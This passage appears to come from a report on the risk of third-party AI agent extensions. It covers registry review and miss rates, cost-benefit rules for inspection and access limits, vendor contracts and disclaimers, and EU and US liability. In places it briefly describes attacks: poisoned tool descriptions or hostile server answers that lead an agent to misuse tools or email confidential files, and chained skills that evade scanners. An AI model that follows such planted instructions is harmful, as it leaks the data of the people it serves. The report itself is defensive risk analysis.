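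The registry's findings may also provide leads with little effort. For scanners that use a language model, Yang and colleagues attribute 64.3% to 90.4% of misses to findings that the scanner rated too low or dismissed. If the registry publishes its complete findings, a company that reads them could catch some of these misses. But many minor findings are weak evidence that a skill is malicious. For example, one scanner reported undeclared network access in 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones.

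Checking installed components together can also reveal risks that a registry can't detect. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a scanner that traces shared resources between installed skills and reports each risky path. It cites an attack that chained marketplace skills, each of which had passed a safety audit. Scanners that examined one skill at a time failed to block many of the chains.

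A company can estimate its own *q* using skills that passed a registry's review but were later removed by the registry as malicious. Inspectors would examine isolated copies of these skills, mixed with harmless ones, without knowing which were which. If they caught 18 of 30 malicious skills, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 41% to 77%. The threshold would then be between $1.4 million and $2.6 million.

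### A rule based on access, reversibility and change

A company can't change *p*, but it controls much of *L* through the access it grants. Suppose a restricted account costs $500 to set up and cuts the loss from a harmful component by 90%. The account is worth its cost when *L* is more than about $295,000, a sixth of the threshold for the better inspection. It also reduces the loss when nobody recognises the attack. The company should therefore limit access first, then decide about inspection based on the loss that is still possible.

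That loss depends on what the component could reach if it were hostile, which can be much more than it advertises. Relatedly, Koc and colleagues argue that trust in a skill depends on its purpose, the authority it requests and the setting in which the agent uses it. The loss also depends on whether the company can undo the harm in time. Staff can correct a wrong calendar entry, but they usually can't recover copied data or a completed payment.

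Finally, the company has to check whether the code can change without its approval. The 0.19% risk applies only to one fixed version. If each later update had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, 30 unreviewed updates would add about 0.3%, more than the original risk.

| Worst likely harm after limiting access | The company has fixed the version | The code can change without approval |
|---|---|---|
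| Minor, or easy to undo | Rely on registry review | Rely on registry review and keep the access limits |
| Exposure of some private data | Rely on the registry for the code, and decide access inside the company | Restrict access further, and prefer a publisher that already holds the data |
| Serious and irreversible | Inspect, and keep limits that would contain a missed attack | Avoid, unless the publisher already has the same power over the company |

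A component in the middle row moves to the bottom row if its possible loss exceeds the inspection threshold.

### Three cases

The losses in these cases are illustrative, and the chance that a component is harmful is 0.19% throughout.

For a remote server that looks up public weather data, the worst likely result is a wrong forecast that costs the company $20,000. Even if the company could inspect the server as thoroughly as local code, with a *q* of 60%, a $2,000 inspection would prevent about $23 in losses on average, so the company should rely on the registry. This assumes that the agent using the server can't access private data, because a hostile answer could contain instructions to misuse another tool. A local version of the server would also need isolation.

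The second component is a remote calendar connector that can read and change appointments. Staff can restore changed appointments but couldn't undo a leak of merger plans, which the company estimates would cost $500,000. Because the company can't read the connector's code, *q* might be 10%, and an inspection would save about $94. Spending $500 to restrict the connector to free and busy times would save about $850 if it prevented 90% of the loss. The company should rely on the registry's review for the remaining risk. If the connector's publisher already hosts the company's calendars, the connector exposes little that the publisher couldn't already see.

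The third is a local payments server, fixed to one version, that could lose the company $15 million. Inspection would save about $2,800 with a *q* of 10% and $17,000 with a *q* of 60%, so it is worth its cost in both cases. Even after the better inspection, the expected loss is still about $11,000, which justifies a payment limit at the bank and human approval for large transfers. If the bank's limit reduced the possible loss to $50,000, inspection would save only about $56 and would no longer be worth its cost. Before skipping inspection, the company would have to be sure that the server couldn't cause other losses, such as leaking payroll records. If the server were available only as a remote service from an unknown publisher, the company should choose another product.

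### The case for full reliance

Shared cost is the best argument for relying completely on registry review. If 1,000 companies each spend $2,000 inspecting the same version, they spend $2 million on work that a registry could do once for $2,000. A registry inspection with a *q* of 60% would be worth its cost to the companies as a group if a harmful component cost each of them more than about $1,800. However, the registry operator would have to pay for an inspection that benefits the companies.

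A registry operator also has evidence its users lack, such as the moderation history that helped ClawHub identify 50 malicious skills no scanner had flagged. A company that examined only the files would have had little chance of catching them. Outside experts tend to report their findings to registries, where one removal protects everyone who has not yet installed the component. Vu (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, found that PyPI already benefited from outside researchers who scanned packages and reported malware to its administrators.

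Many small firms have nobody who can inspect code. For a firm that would lose $200,000 from a harmful component, the expected loss across 40 components is about $15,000. Even with a *q* of 60%, inspecting them all would cost $80,000 and prevent only about $9,000 of that loss. An inexperienced inspector would probably prevent much less and might give the firm false confidence.

### The case against full reliance

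A registry has to choose one balance between misses and false alarms for all its users. The administrators Vu studied considered even a 0.01% false alarm rate too high, because a busy registry would have so many alarms to handle. The tools he tested had rates of 15% to 97%, and when their rules were made strict enough to avoid false alarms, they caught little malware. A company considering 40 components can tolerate a rate of 20%, because it would have only about eight false alarms to look into. It can therefore catch attacks that a registry would let through to avoid false alarms.

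Attackers can also resubmit until they pass, so the miss rate for a determined attacker may be close to 100%, as it was for Cheng and colleagues at Amazon's voice store. If every harmful component got through, *p* would be 0.62%, which is worse than the 0.5% base rate because the review would still remove a fifth of the harmless components. One successful attack would reach every company that relied on the registry. Even known attacks can persist. Unit 42 found that a server used in earlier campaigns on ClawHub was still being used for new malicious skills more than three months after researchers first exposed it.

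A company that relies entirely on the registry may also have no inventory of its components, and without an inventory it can't act when the registry removes a component.

The shared-cost argument covers only the code of a fixed version. Each company still has to limit access itself, but a small firm can often do so without reading code. Small firms can also afford a second scan. At the prices Yang and colleagues report, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 costs about a tenth of a cent per skill. It flags 6.3% of benign skills, so if checking a false alarm takes ten minutes at $100 an hour, the total is about $1 per skill. Even with a *q* of 10%, the scan would pay for itself once the possible loss exceeded about $5,600, excluding setup costs.

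Full reliance is therefore reasonable when access limits keep the possible loss below the inspection threshold and the company still keeps an inventory. Registries could make full reliance reasonable for riskier components by publishing tested miss rates. If a registry showed that its complete review missed only 5% of harmful components, and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold for a *q* of 60% would rise from $1.8 million to about $10.6 million, more than twice the average breach cost reported by IBM.

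## What vendors promise and disclaim when they run the registry

Agent vendors that run registries use help pages and policies to explain what they check, and contracts to set who bears the loss when a check fails. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a registry for their own agents, and both are much more cautious in their contracts than in their public descriptions.

### How Anthropic's "Verified" label changed in 2026

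In its Software Directory Policy, dated 15 April 2026, Anthropic says it reviews submissions against its standards for "safety, security, and compatibility" before listing and on an ongoing basis. It was still using this wording in August.

The same year, Anthropic withdrew a similar claim about its Verified connectors. As of 27 June, Anthropic's *Connector verification* stated that the company had reviewed these connectors "for quality and security". On 12 July, its *Connectors directory* still claimed that Anthropic reviewed them for security, reliability and compatibility. By 23 October, Anthropic had replaced that sentence with a warning that verification is not a security audit. On 22 November, Anthropic described verification as a test of quality and compatibility and repeated the warning.

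The order of the two wordings is clear, because in July Anthropic was still directing publishers to an older submission portal for Team and Enterprise organisations, and in October to a newer one open to anyone on a paid plan. But Anthropic gives no reason for the new wording. Its reviewers may have stopped doing security checks, or they may never have done proper ones. A company therefore can't tell from the checkmark whether a connector approved in the spring was checked more closely than later ones. Companies that rely on a label should keep a dated copy of its definition with each approval.

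The checkmark became more useful to publishers while Anthropic promised less about it. In June, Anthropic said that a listing and its label did not change what a connector could do. By November, the label affected some of what a connector could do, such as whether an app inside it could embed websites in Claude.

The policy and the newer wording can both be accurate, because the policy's security rules mostly concern how software treats users and their data, while a security audit would also look for flaws in the code. A customer who takes "review for security" to mean a search for vulnerabilities is assuming more than Anthropic now claims.

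Anthropic has strengthened its description of plugin review. In February 2026, it described a "basic automated review" of submissions, with additional review for plugins that carried an "Anthropic Verified" badge. By 1 December, it was running a security scan on each new version before it could go live, and a reviewer had to clear any version the scan held back. By default, a reviewer also publishes every version, but Anthropic lets some publishers release later versions automatically once they pass the scan. But Anthropic's guide to plugins warns users that the company can't verify that the software works as intended.

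### Anthropic's contracts

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for business customers, features that third parties supply through Claude are not part of Anthropic's services, and Anthropic "is not responsible for them". Anthropic gives no warranty on third-party products. If a customer has a valid claim, Anthropic owes at most the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits or lost data. These limits also apply to negligence claims, as far as the law allows.

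A customer could reasonably argue that the review isn't a third party's feature, because Anthropic carries it out and the contract also covers Anthropic's related tools, documentation and services. But this reading wouldn't gain the customer much, because Anthropic provides its own services "as is" and the same cap applies to them. The security sentence in the Software Directory Policy is also hard to present as a contractual promise, because that policy isn't among the three that the contract lists as binding on customers.

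A hypothetical company pays Anthropic $300,000 a year and loses $5 million through a harmful connector, including $2 million in lost business. The contract excludes liability for lost business, and Anthropic would owe at most $300,000 of the remaining $3 million, so the company would bear at least 94% of the loss even if it won its claim. It would have to arbitrate the claim in San Francisco or, for European customers, Dublin. Arbitration awards are usually private, so one customer's case might not show others how the clauses work in practice.

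Anthropic also promises to defend customers against lawsuits, but only over claims that Claude or its output violates someone's intellectual property. The cap doesn't apply to this promise, which excludes claims that arise from combining Claude with technology from elsewhere. If a connector leaks personal data and the people affected sue the customer, Anthropic has no duty under this clause to defend the customer.

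Publishers accept a separate contract, Anthropic's Software Directory Terms. Under these terms, Anthropic has no duty to monitor listed software but may test it for security vulnerabilities at any time. Publishers guarantee that their software complies with the law and Anthropic's policy, and agree to cover Anthropic's losses from claims related to the software. They must also provide a way to report vulnerabilities and investigate the reports with reasonable care.

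This indemnity protects Anthropic, not customers. The Directory Terms don't require the publisher to compensate a company that installed its software, so the company depends on whatever the publisher offers in its own terms. The indemnity is also worth only as much as Anthropic can collect from the publisher, which may be millions from an established software firm but will be nothing from an attacker who registered under a false name.

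### OpenAI's standards and terms

In *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, OpenAI invites developers to submit apps for review and makes those that meet its "quality and safety standards" eligible for publication. Its *Plugin guidelines* apply to every plugin in the directory shared by ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI describes this ecosystem as "built on trust" and requires publishers to verify their identity.

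Several of the guidelines address weaknesses that attackers have used elsewhere. Publishers may not hide or encode instructions, or write descriptions that steer the model towards or away from other plugins. They must also expose each operation as a separate tool. Otherwise a publisher could submit one harmless-looking tool that runs any command it receives, and the reviewer would never see the operations behind it. OpenAI scans skills automatically.

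OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, state that third-party apps are "not developed or verified by OpenAI" and that customers use them at their own risk. OpenAI may review apps but doesn't have to. Under the terms, customers should not enable an app unless they know and trust the service behind it and have read its terms and privacy policy. In effect, OpenAI asks customers to do the inspection that a company might hope to skip by using a reviewed directory.

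OpenAI can reconcile the two documents because the guidelines require publishers to prove their identity, while the contract disclaims any verification of the app. A user who sees that OpenAI verifies publishers and reviews submissions could easily miss the difference.

OpenAI's terms also disclaim responsibility for data once ChatGPT has sent it to someone else's app. They make customers responsible for supervising its agentic features and for what those features do on their behalf. If a poisoned tool description led an agent to email a confidential file, OpenAI could argue that this was the customer's action, even though the customer hadn't asked for it.

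The contract's clauses on apps might not cover skills. OpenAI defines an app as something that lets ChatGPT exchange information with an outside application or website, and a plugin made up only of written instructions may not do that. If the clauses don't apply, the customer is left with OpenAI's general terms.

OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (December 2025) make publishers solely responsible for their apps and require them to maintain reasonable security and tell OpenAI promptly about vulnerabilities and breaches. Publishers also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims, while OpenAI's total liability to a publisher is $100.

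### Who bears the loss

| Contract | Operator's position on third-party components | Limit on the operator's liability | Who indemnifies whom | What the customer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and business customer | Not responsible; no warranty | Fees from the previous 12 months; no lost profits or data | Anthropic covers the customer for intellectual property claims only | At most the capped fees, if Anthropic is liable at all |
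| Anthropic and publisher | May test or remove; no duty to monitor | No liability to the publisher for removal | Publisher covers Anthropic | Nothing under this contract |
| OpenAI and customer | Not verified; used at the customer's own risk | Set in the customer's main agreement | OpenAI covers business customers for intellectual property claims, but not over output taken from third-party content | Depends on the main agreement; no specific remedy for a harmful app |
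| OpenAI and publisher | May test or remove; no duty to monitor | $100 in total | Publisher covers OpenAI | Nothing under this contract |

Under both vendors' terms, the publisher promises to cover the vendor if a component causes harm, and the customer accepts that the vendor owes it little or nothing. The customer's best prospect of compensation is therefore the publisher, with whom it may have no negotiated contract. Before installing a component with access to valuable data, a company should check whether the publisher accepts liability in its own terms and has the money or insurance to pay.

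Disclaimers of this kind don't prove that the review is poor, because even a careful operator has good reason to refuse unlimited liability for software it didn't write, and lawyers tend to draft such clauses broadly. But the disclaimers do affect how much an operator gains financially from reviewing carefully.

### When the operator also sells the agent

In the earlier example of shared inspection, a $2,000 check per component was worthwhile for 1,000 companies as a group if a harmful component would cost each of them more than about $1,800. Under the same assumptions, an operator that paid for the check itself and considered only its own losses would need each harmful component it listed to cost it more than about $1.8 million in compensation, lost customers and damaged reputation. Because the contracts keep compensation close to zero, nearly all of that loss would have to come from customers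 and reputation.

The operator also benefits from a large catalogue, because an agent that connects to more services is easier to sell. Anthropic charges nothing for a listing and says it never will, so its benefit comes from selling the agent. By default, its connector directory lists any submission that passes an automated scan, which reflects this incentive.

Operators influence which components people choose by ranking and suggesting them. Anthropic ranks connectors by usage, and Claude may suggest any of them during a conversation. OpenAI may suggest plugins or place them more prominently if they have proven useful and their users are satisfied. Neither company mentions security as a reason to promote a component. A harmful component that works well can satisfy its users for months, as postmark-mcp presumably did until someone noticed it was copying emails.

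In April 2026, Anthropic said that it did not recommend one connector over another, had one review process for everyone and gave no connector a preferred designation. By June it had separate Verified and Community labels. Users choosing between two calendar connectors will probably treat the Verified checkmark as a recommendation, even if Anthropic means it only as a record of closer review. Anthropic also initiates strategic partnerships with some publishers, which may make it reluctant to delist them, though there is no public evidence that it has ever protected a partner.

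A vendor that runs the registry also judges how well its own review works. It knows how many submissions it rejected, how many approved components it later removed and how long each removal took. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in its directory documents to publish these figures. OpenClaw released ClawHub's scan data, which made the registry's failures easier to document, and other vendors may take that as a reason to publish less.

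Vendors still have strong reasons to be careful. Many customers would blame the agent for damage done by a component, regardless of the contract, and a vendor that sells to large companies could lose far more than $1.8 million if a few of them left. This incentive is weakest when harm is hard to trace. If a remote server secretly copies data, the victim may never connect the leak to the component or the registry that listed it.

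The vendor also has information and powers that no single customer has. Anthropic collects technical data about listed software and shows publishers their server's usage and health. It could use that data to notice, for example, that a connector used by hundreds of companies had changed its tool descriptions overnight. Both vendors reserve the right to remove a component at any time, for any reason, so their contracts with publishers need not delay a removal.

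Removing a listing doesn't always disable the component. When a publisher delists a plugin, Anthropic stops updating installed copies and "may" remove them, and the delisting can take time to reach every Claude app. If a publisher moves a connector's server to a new address, users who connected earlier stay on the old one, and Claude then shows their connector as "Custom", the label for connectors that Anthropic hasn't reviewed. When an administrator sees an unexpected Custom connector, it may have come from the directory. OpenAI can probably cut off an app more easily, because requests to apps pass through its service.

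### A registry without an agent to sell

The Model Context Protocol project runs the official MCP Registry as an index for many agents, and the project has no agent or other product whose sales depend on the size of the catalogue. The registry requires more proof of identity than Anthropic's connector directory does, but it doesn't check the software at all.

Independence therefore removes a conflict of interest but doesn't provide money for a review. It also leaves the registry without software on users' machines, so the registry can't see what a component does there or switch it off.

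An independent registry could hold the records of publishers and versions, while each agent vendor blocks harmful components in its own agent and an outside body submits test components to measure what each vendor's review misses. The sub-registries that SafeDep wants others to build on top of the official index would be a first step, but whoever ran them would need to pay reviewers. If the agent vendors paid, the conflict of interest would partly return.

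### Minimum duties for operators

Because operators accept so little responsibility by contract, some people want to impose basic duties on them. *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) gives the example of a finance team that installs a component to reconcile invoices. A week later, a supplier calls to say that a confidential attachment has been forwarded. Nobody can establish which component ran, what it sent, whether it had changed since installation or whether disabling it would work.

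Bouzoukas argues that before a marketplace distributes components at scale, its own records should be able to show what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it was stopped. He turns these four requirements into six duties, and the two vendors currently meet them only in part.

| Duty proposed by Bouzoukas | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the publisher and track versions | Plugins: confirms that the publisher can write to the repository and records each scanned commit. Connectors: no proof of domain ownership | Publishers must verify their identity |
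| Disclose access in plain language | Labels on tools; privacy policy | Labels on tools; privacy policy that users can read before installing |
| Limit risky actions by default | Bans components that transfer money | Bans components that transfer money |
| Give users a readable record of activity | No commitment in the directory policy or terms | Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may have access to usage logs |
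| Be able to stop a component | May remove any listing; installed plugins may stay | May remove any app from its services |
| Set removal deadlines and notify users | No deadline or notice in the directory policy or terms | No deadline or notice in the service or developer terms |

The duty to stop a component and notify its users is the one best supported by evidence. A deadline would have shortened omnicogg's stay on ClawHub after JFrog's report, and a notice would have told users of removed skills that their machines might still be infected. Neither requires a better scanner, and an operator that knows which accounts installed a component can notify them with little effort.

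The duty to keep records is harder to assign. A registry that only lists software can't record what ran, but the agent can, so the duty suits a vendor that controls both. The official MCP Registry could never provide the answers to three of the four questions. Even an agent's records can't show what a remote server did with the data or what a local script did without reporting back.

Central records would also be dangerous, because a vendor that logged every tool call for every customer would hold a detailed account of those companies' business that attackers would want to steal. Bouzoukas doesn't discuss this risk. It would be safer for the vendor to build the logging into the agent and for each company to store its own logs, as the NSA recommends. The operator would then keep only what it needs for a recall, such as who published each version, which access it requested, who installed it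 and when the operator disabled it.

Bouzoukas also wants registries to publish the share of components that have a verified publisher and clear access disclosures, and the typical time they take to disable and remove a component after judging it malicious. Independent reviewers would check both figures against logs. He accepts that operators can game metrics, and the second figure has a loophole. An operator could ignore a public warning for two months, then judge the component malicious, remove it within the hour and report a response time of one hour. Counting from the first credible outside report would close the loophole.

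Neither figure measures how many harmful components get through. A registry could verify every publisher and remove malware within minutes of finding it, and still miss most of what attackers submit. Proof of identity would not have stopped the attack on MemTensor, for example. The proposal would limit damage and help victims work out what happened, but a company would still need a tested miss rate to decide whether to skip its own inspection.

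The duties could also favour large companies. Bouzoukas expects smaller marketplaces to manage, because the duties are basic and outsiders can verify them. That is plausible for publisher checks and removal notices, but less so for a kill switch. An independent registry can offer a kill switch only if agent vendors honour its removals, and those vendors may run competing registries.

He suggests enforcing the duties through consumer protection law, public procurement and technical standards. Companies don't have to wait for governments and can ask for the same commitments when they buy an agent. Anthropic's commercial terms allow changes in writing if both parties sign. A large customer could ask for notice within 24 hours when Anthropic removes a component for security reasons, along with a list of its own accounts that had installed it. Smaller customers will probably have to accept the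 standard terms, so they would benefit most if the duties applied generally.

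## Who is legally liable when a reviewed component causes harm

Suppose an online retailer with customers in the European Union and California uses an AI agent to answer support questions. The retailer gives the agent a remote connector that looks up deliveries. The agent's vendor lists the connector in its own directory and marks it as reviewed. Months later, an attacker breaks into the connector publisher's servers and uses the connector's access to copy the names, addresses and orders of 40,000 customers.

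Attackers have already done this with ordinary business software. Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce Tells Clients It Won't Pay Hackers for Extortion* (2025) reports that a large theft from users of Salesforce, a system for managing customer records, involved Drift, an add-on made by Salesloft. According to Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026), an attacker broke into the market intelligence platform Klue in June 2026 and used credentials held there to copy records from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce (2026) disconnected Klue's app and said the problem did not come from a vulnerability in the Salesforce platform.

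### What the company owes its customers

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the retailer is the "controller" of its customers' data because it decides why and how to use them. It must take security measures appropriate to the risk, and it remains responsible when it passes the data to a supplier. It must notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours.

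Customers can claim compensation for financial loss and for distress. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the controller has to prove that its security was adequate. The directory's label would be part of the retailer's evidence, probably a small part. The GDPR lets a controller cite a supplier's certificate as one sign that it chose the supplier carefully, but only if the certificate comes from an officially approved scheme, and agent registries' badges don't appear to. A court would probably care more about why a delivery connector that needs one order number at a time could read 40,000 full records.

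Total damages can be large even when each claim is small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be fair for a Facebook user whose only harm was losing control of personal data. At that rate, the retailer would owe €4 million if all 40,000 customers claimed successfully, though many people never claim.

In the United States, victims have often sued the company they dealt with and not the software platform. Scores of federal suits were filed against Salesforce and its clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Air France Customers Drop Lawsuit Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025). The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025) lists the insurers Allianz and Farmers, the fashion house Louis Vuitton and the credit agency TransUnion among the companies whose databases attackers allegedly entered by tricking people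 into giving them access. Bloomberg Law's *Only TransUnion Cases Set to Merge Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025) reports that, according to the panel, most complaints did not mention Salesforce at all.

One of these suits shows how a platform's warnings can be used against its customers. *Salesforce Data Breach Was 'Highly Preventable', Louis Vuitton Lawsuit Claims* (Martin, 2026) describes a complaint against Louis Vuitton by Adriana Winkler, a customer from Maryland. Salesforce had warned about this kind of attack in March 2025 and recommended five measures. Winkler alleges that Louis Vuitton had taken none of them before the theft in June. A lawyer for the retailer's customers could make the same argument about a reviewed component. Anthropic now warns that its Verified label "isn't a security audit", and the NSA and its foreign partners have published advice on limiting what components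 can reach. A retailer that ignored both would find it hard to argue that it had reasonably relied on the label.

Many such suits fail for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the security. A judge dismissed every suit filed before hackers published the data they had stolen through the file-transfer system MOVEit, because those plaintiffs could not plausibly link any harm to the breach (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data*, 2026). Another supplier won because the plaintiffs hadn't identified which state's law applied (Bloomberg Law, *Smart ERP Defeats Suit Over Data Breach Affecting 79,000 People*). IBM and a Johnson & Johnson company also defeated a suit over patients' records (Eslinger, *IBM, J&J Get Incurable Data Breach Suit Tossed For Good*, 2026).

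A bank in the retailer's position would find it harder to blame anyone else. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms that use outside technology services remain "fully responsible" for their own legal duties at all times. Before signing a contract, a bank must assess the supplier, and the contract must cover matters such as where the supplier processes data, how it helps after an incident and when the bank can terminate. The bank must also keep a register of these contracts. An employee who connects a remote server by accepting its standard terms is unlikely to meet these requirements, even if a marketplace has labelled the server as reviewed.

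### What the publisher owes the company

The publisher of the delivery connector is a "processor" under the GDPR because it handles the records on the retailer's behalf. It has its own duty to keep the records secure, and it needs a written contract with the retailer that sets out what it may do with them. If the retailer only clicked through a sign-in page, that contract may not exist, in which case both companies would be in breach.

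When the retailer and the publisher are both responsible for a leak, a customer can claim the full loss from either. Whoever pays can recover the other's share. The retailer therefore carries the risk that the publisher can't pay.

The agent vendor may also be a processor, since the records pass through its service. A processor that brings in another processor is liable to the controller for the second processor's failures, so the vendor would be liable to the retailer for the leak if it had brought in the publisher. The vendors' contracts, however, treat connectors as third-party products that the customer chooses, which suggests that the customer brought in the publisher. A regulator could look beyond the wording, particularly if the vendor's agent had suggested the connector, but the customer's decision to connect it would be good evidence for the vendor.

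In the United States, the customers might also sue the publisher for negligence, although they never dealt with it. In Inside Class Actions' *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed* (2024), the defendant was Accellion, whose file-transfer program other companies had used to move people's data. The court considered four factors:

- whether the victims depended on the defendant
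- whether the defendant had control
- whether the duty would extend to a limited group
- whether the defendant benefited

The court found all four in the complaint and let the claim proceed. It stressed that the victims could "not have protected themselves through their own vigilance". The retailer's customers are in the same position towards the connector's publisher. Because this was an early ruling, it didn't establish that Accellion had been careless.

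The Drift theft led to a suit of this kind. *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* (Caulder, 2025) reports that the plaintiffs sued both Salesloft and AppFolio, which makes software for the property industry, over a breach affecting the data of more than 72,000 people who had dealt with AppFolio's customers. Salesloft corresponds to the publisher in the connector example, and AppFolio to the retailer.

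### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It applies in stages:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including secure design and due diligence on third-party components |

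In July 2026 the EU's legal database still listed the 20 November 2024 text as the current consolidated version, so these dates should hold unless the EU has amended the act since then.

The reporting duty already covers products that were on the market before it began. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning. It must also inform affected users.

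From December 2027, the European Union (2024) will require manufacturers to "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties". This duty clearly covers a code library that an agent vendor builds into its agent, but less clearly covers a connector that a customer adds later, which is arguably a separate product with its own manufacturer. A plugin that the vendor supplies with the agent falls somewhere in between. If a vendor had to show due diligence for everything in its catalogue, its voluntary review would become a legal obligation, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

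The act may not cover the delivery connector itself. It covers online processing that a product depends on and that the product's manufacturer is responsible for, but generally not a standalone web service. It also largely exempts noncommercial open-source software, which excludes many local MCP servers. Under the act's introductory text, hosting software in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it, so a registry such as ClawHub would probably not have a distributor's duties unless its operator supplied the software commercially.

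None of these duties gives the retailer a right to compensation, but a breach of mandatory security rules makes it easier for an injured person to prove in court that a product was defective.

### Product liability from December 2026

The EU's new product liability rules have only just started to apply. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected that date from 9 December, which some official summaries, such as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, still give. Member states had until 9 December to write the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A connector first available in the EU before 9 December 2026 falls under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

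The new directive expressly treats software as a product, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. But it compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| Harm from a defective component | Compensation under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Hackers copy customers' records | No, unless a customer suffers a medically recognised psychological injury |
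| An agent deletes a person's family photos | Yes |
| An agent deletes the retailer's order database | No |
| A wrong command to a heating system sets fire to a home | Yes |

The directive covers the "destruction or corruption" of data that are not used for professional purposes. A leak leaves the original data intact, so the retailer's customers would have to claim under the GDPR instead. The retailer has no claim under the directive in any of these cases because it is a company.

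Where the directive does apply, it could make the agent vendor liable. A product's manufacturer is also liable for a defective component connected to the product within the "manufacturer's control", which includes authorising or consenting to the connection. An agent vendor that reviews a connector, lists it and lets users add it with one click has arguably consented. But the directive's introductory text excludes manufacturers that merely make a connection technically possible or recommend a brand. A vendor that examines each connector and can refuse it does more than recommend one, though listing alone may be only a recommendation. No court has decided the point, and the case for liability would be weaker for connectors that users add by typing in an address.

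A vendor with control could no longer use its contracts to limit its liability to the injured person, or reduce what it owes because a hacker contributed to the harm. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That defence isn't available when the cause is software under the manufacturer's control, including an update, so the vendor could still be liable for a connector that became harmful after its review.

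The directive also makes it easier to prove a case about a remote server whose code outsiders can't read. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

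Online platforms face a narrower rule. They can be liable if consumers can buy from traders through them and an average consumer would think the platform itself, or someone under its control, supplied the product. Even then, a platform avoids liability if, within a month of a request, it names a responsible company in the EU or whoever supplied it with the product. A registry that doesn't verify its publishers' identities may be unable to do this.

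### The registry operator's protection in Europe

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a registry operator that hosts publishers' skills is not liable for an illegal one as long as it doesn't know about it and, in damages claims, isn't aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once the operator knows, it must act quickly to remove the skill or block access to it. It has no general duty to monitor what it hosts.

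An operator does not lose this protection by reviewing skills voluntarily. Under the act, good-faith checks do not by themselves make a host liable, so an operator that scans every skill and misses a harmful one is in much the same position as one that never looked. The act therefore removes one reason for registries to avoid reviewing, but it gives them little reason to review well.

A marketplace can lose the exemption once someone reports a harmful component to it. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful operator could recognise the illegality from it without detailed legal analysis. Omnicogg, for example, stayed on ClawHub for weeks after JFrog publicly reported it as malicious. If JFrog or anyone else had also sent ClawHub a clear notice, a European victim who installed the skill then could argue that the exemption no longer applied. A public article that the operator never read would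 be weaker evidence of knowledge.

An operator can also lose the exemption by taking an active role. In a 2011 case between L'Oréal and eBay, the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace takes an active role when it helps sellers promote their offers or improve how they are presented. In a 2021 case about YouTube, the court was more lenient and held that automated recommendations don't by themselves show that a platform knows about specific illegal content. An agent's recommendation of a connector during a conversation is closer to promotion than a list of search results, though a court might still treat it as an automated recommendation.

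The exemption covers only what other people supply. If an operator publishes a false description of its own review, national law on misleading statements applies to that description as it would to any other company's advertising.

### Section 230 and the operator's own claims

US law makes a similar distinction. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied it to an app store in *Diep v. Apple* (2024). Several large agent vendors have their headquarters in those states.

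Hadona Diep and Ryumei Nagao downloaded Toast Plus, a fake cryptocurrency wallet, from Apple's App Store. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things in its Latest Section 230*, gives their losses as about $5,000 and $500,000. They sued Apple on ten grounds. The court rejected seven, including negligence, because those claims blamed Apple for approving the app or failing to monitor or remove it. It treated these as publishing decisions, which Section 230 protects.

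The other three grounds were consumer protection claims about Apple's own statements. According to an earlier ruling by the trial court, the Northern District of California, the plaintiffs alleged that Apple had called its store "a safe and trusted place" and promised high standards of privacy and security for every app. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 doesn't protect Apple from these claims, because Apple wrote the statements itself. It also held that Apple's terms could limit its liability for breach of contract or warranty, but not for its own false or misleading statements.

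The plaintiffs still had to explain what was false, why it would mislead a reasonable consumer, how they had relied on it and what they lost as a result. Their complaint didn't do this, so the court sent the case back to let them rewrite it and expressed no view on whether they should win. The decision isn't binding precedent. Goldman, a law professor, calls the revival of the claims "tone-deaf". One concern is that almost any complaint about a bad listing can be rewritten as a complaint about advertising, which would leave Section 230 with little effect on stores that promote their safety.

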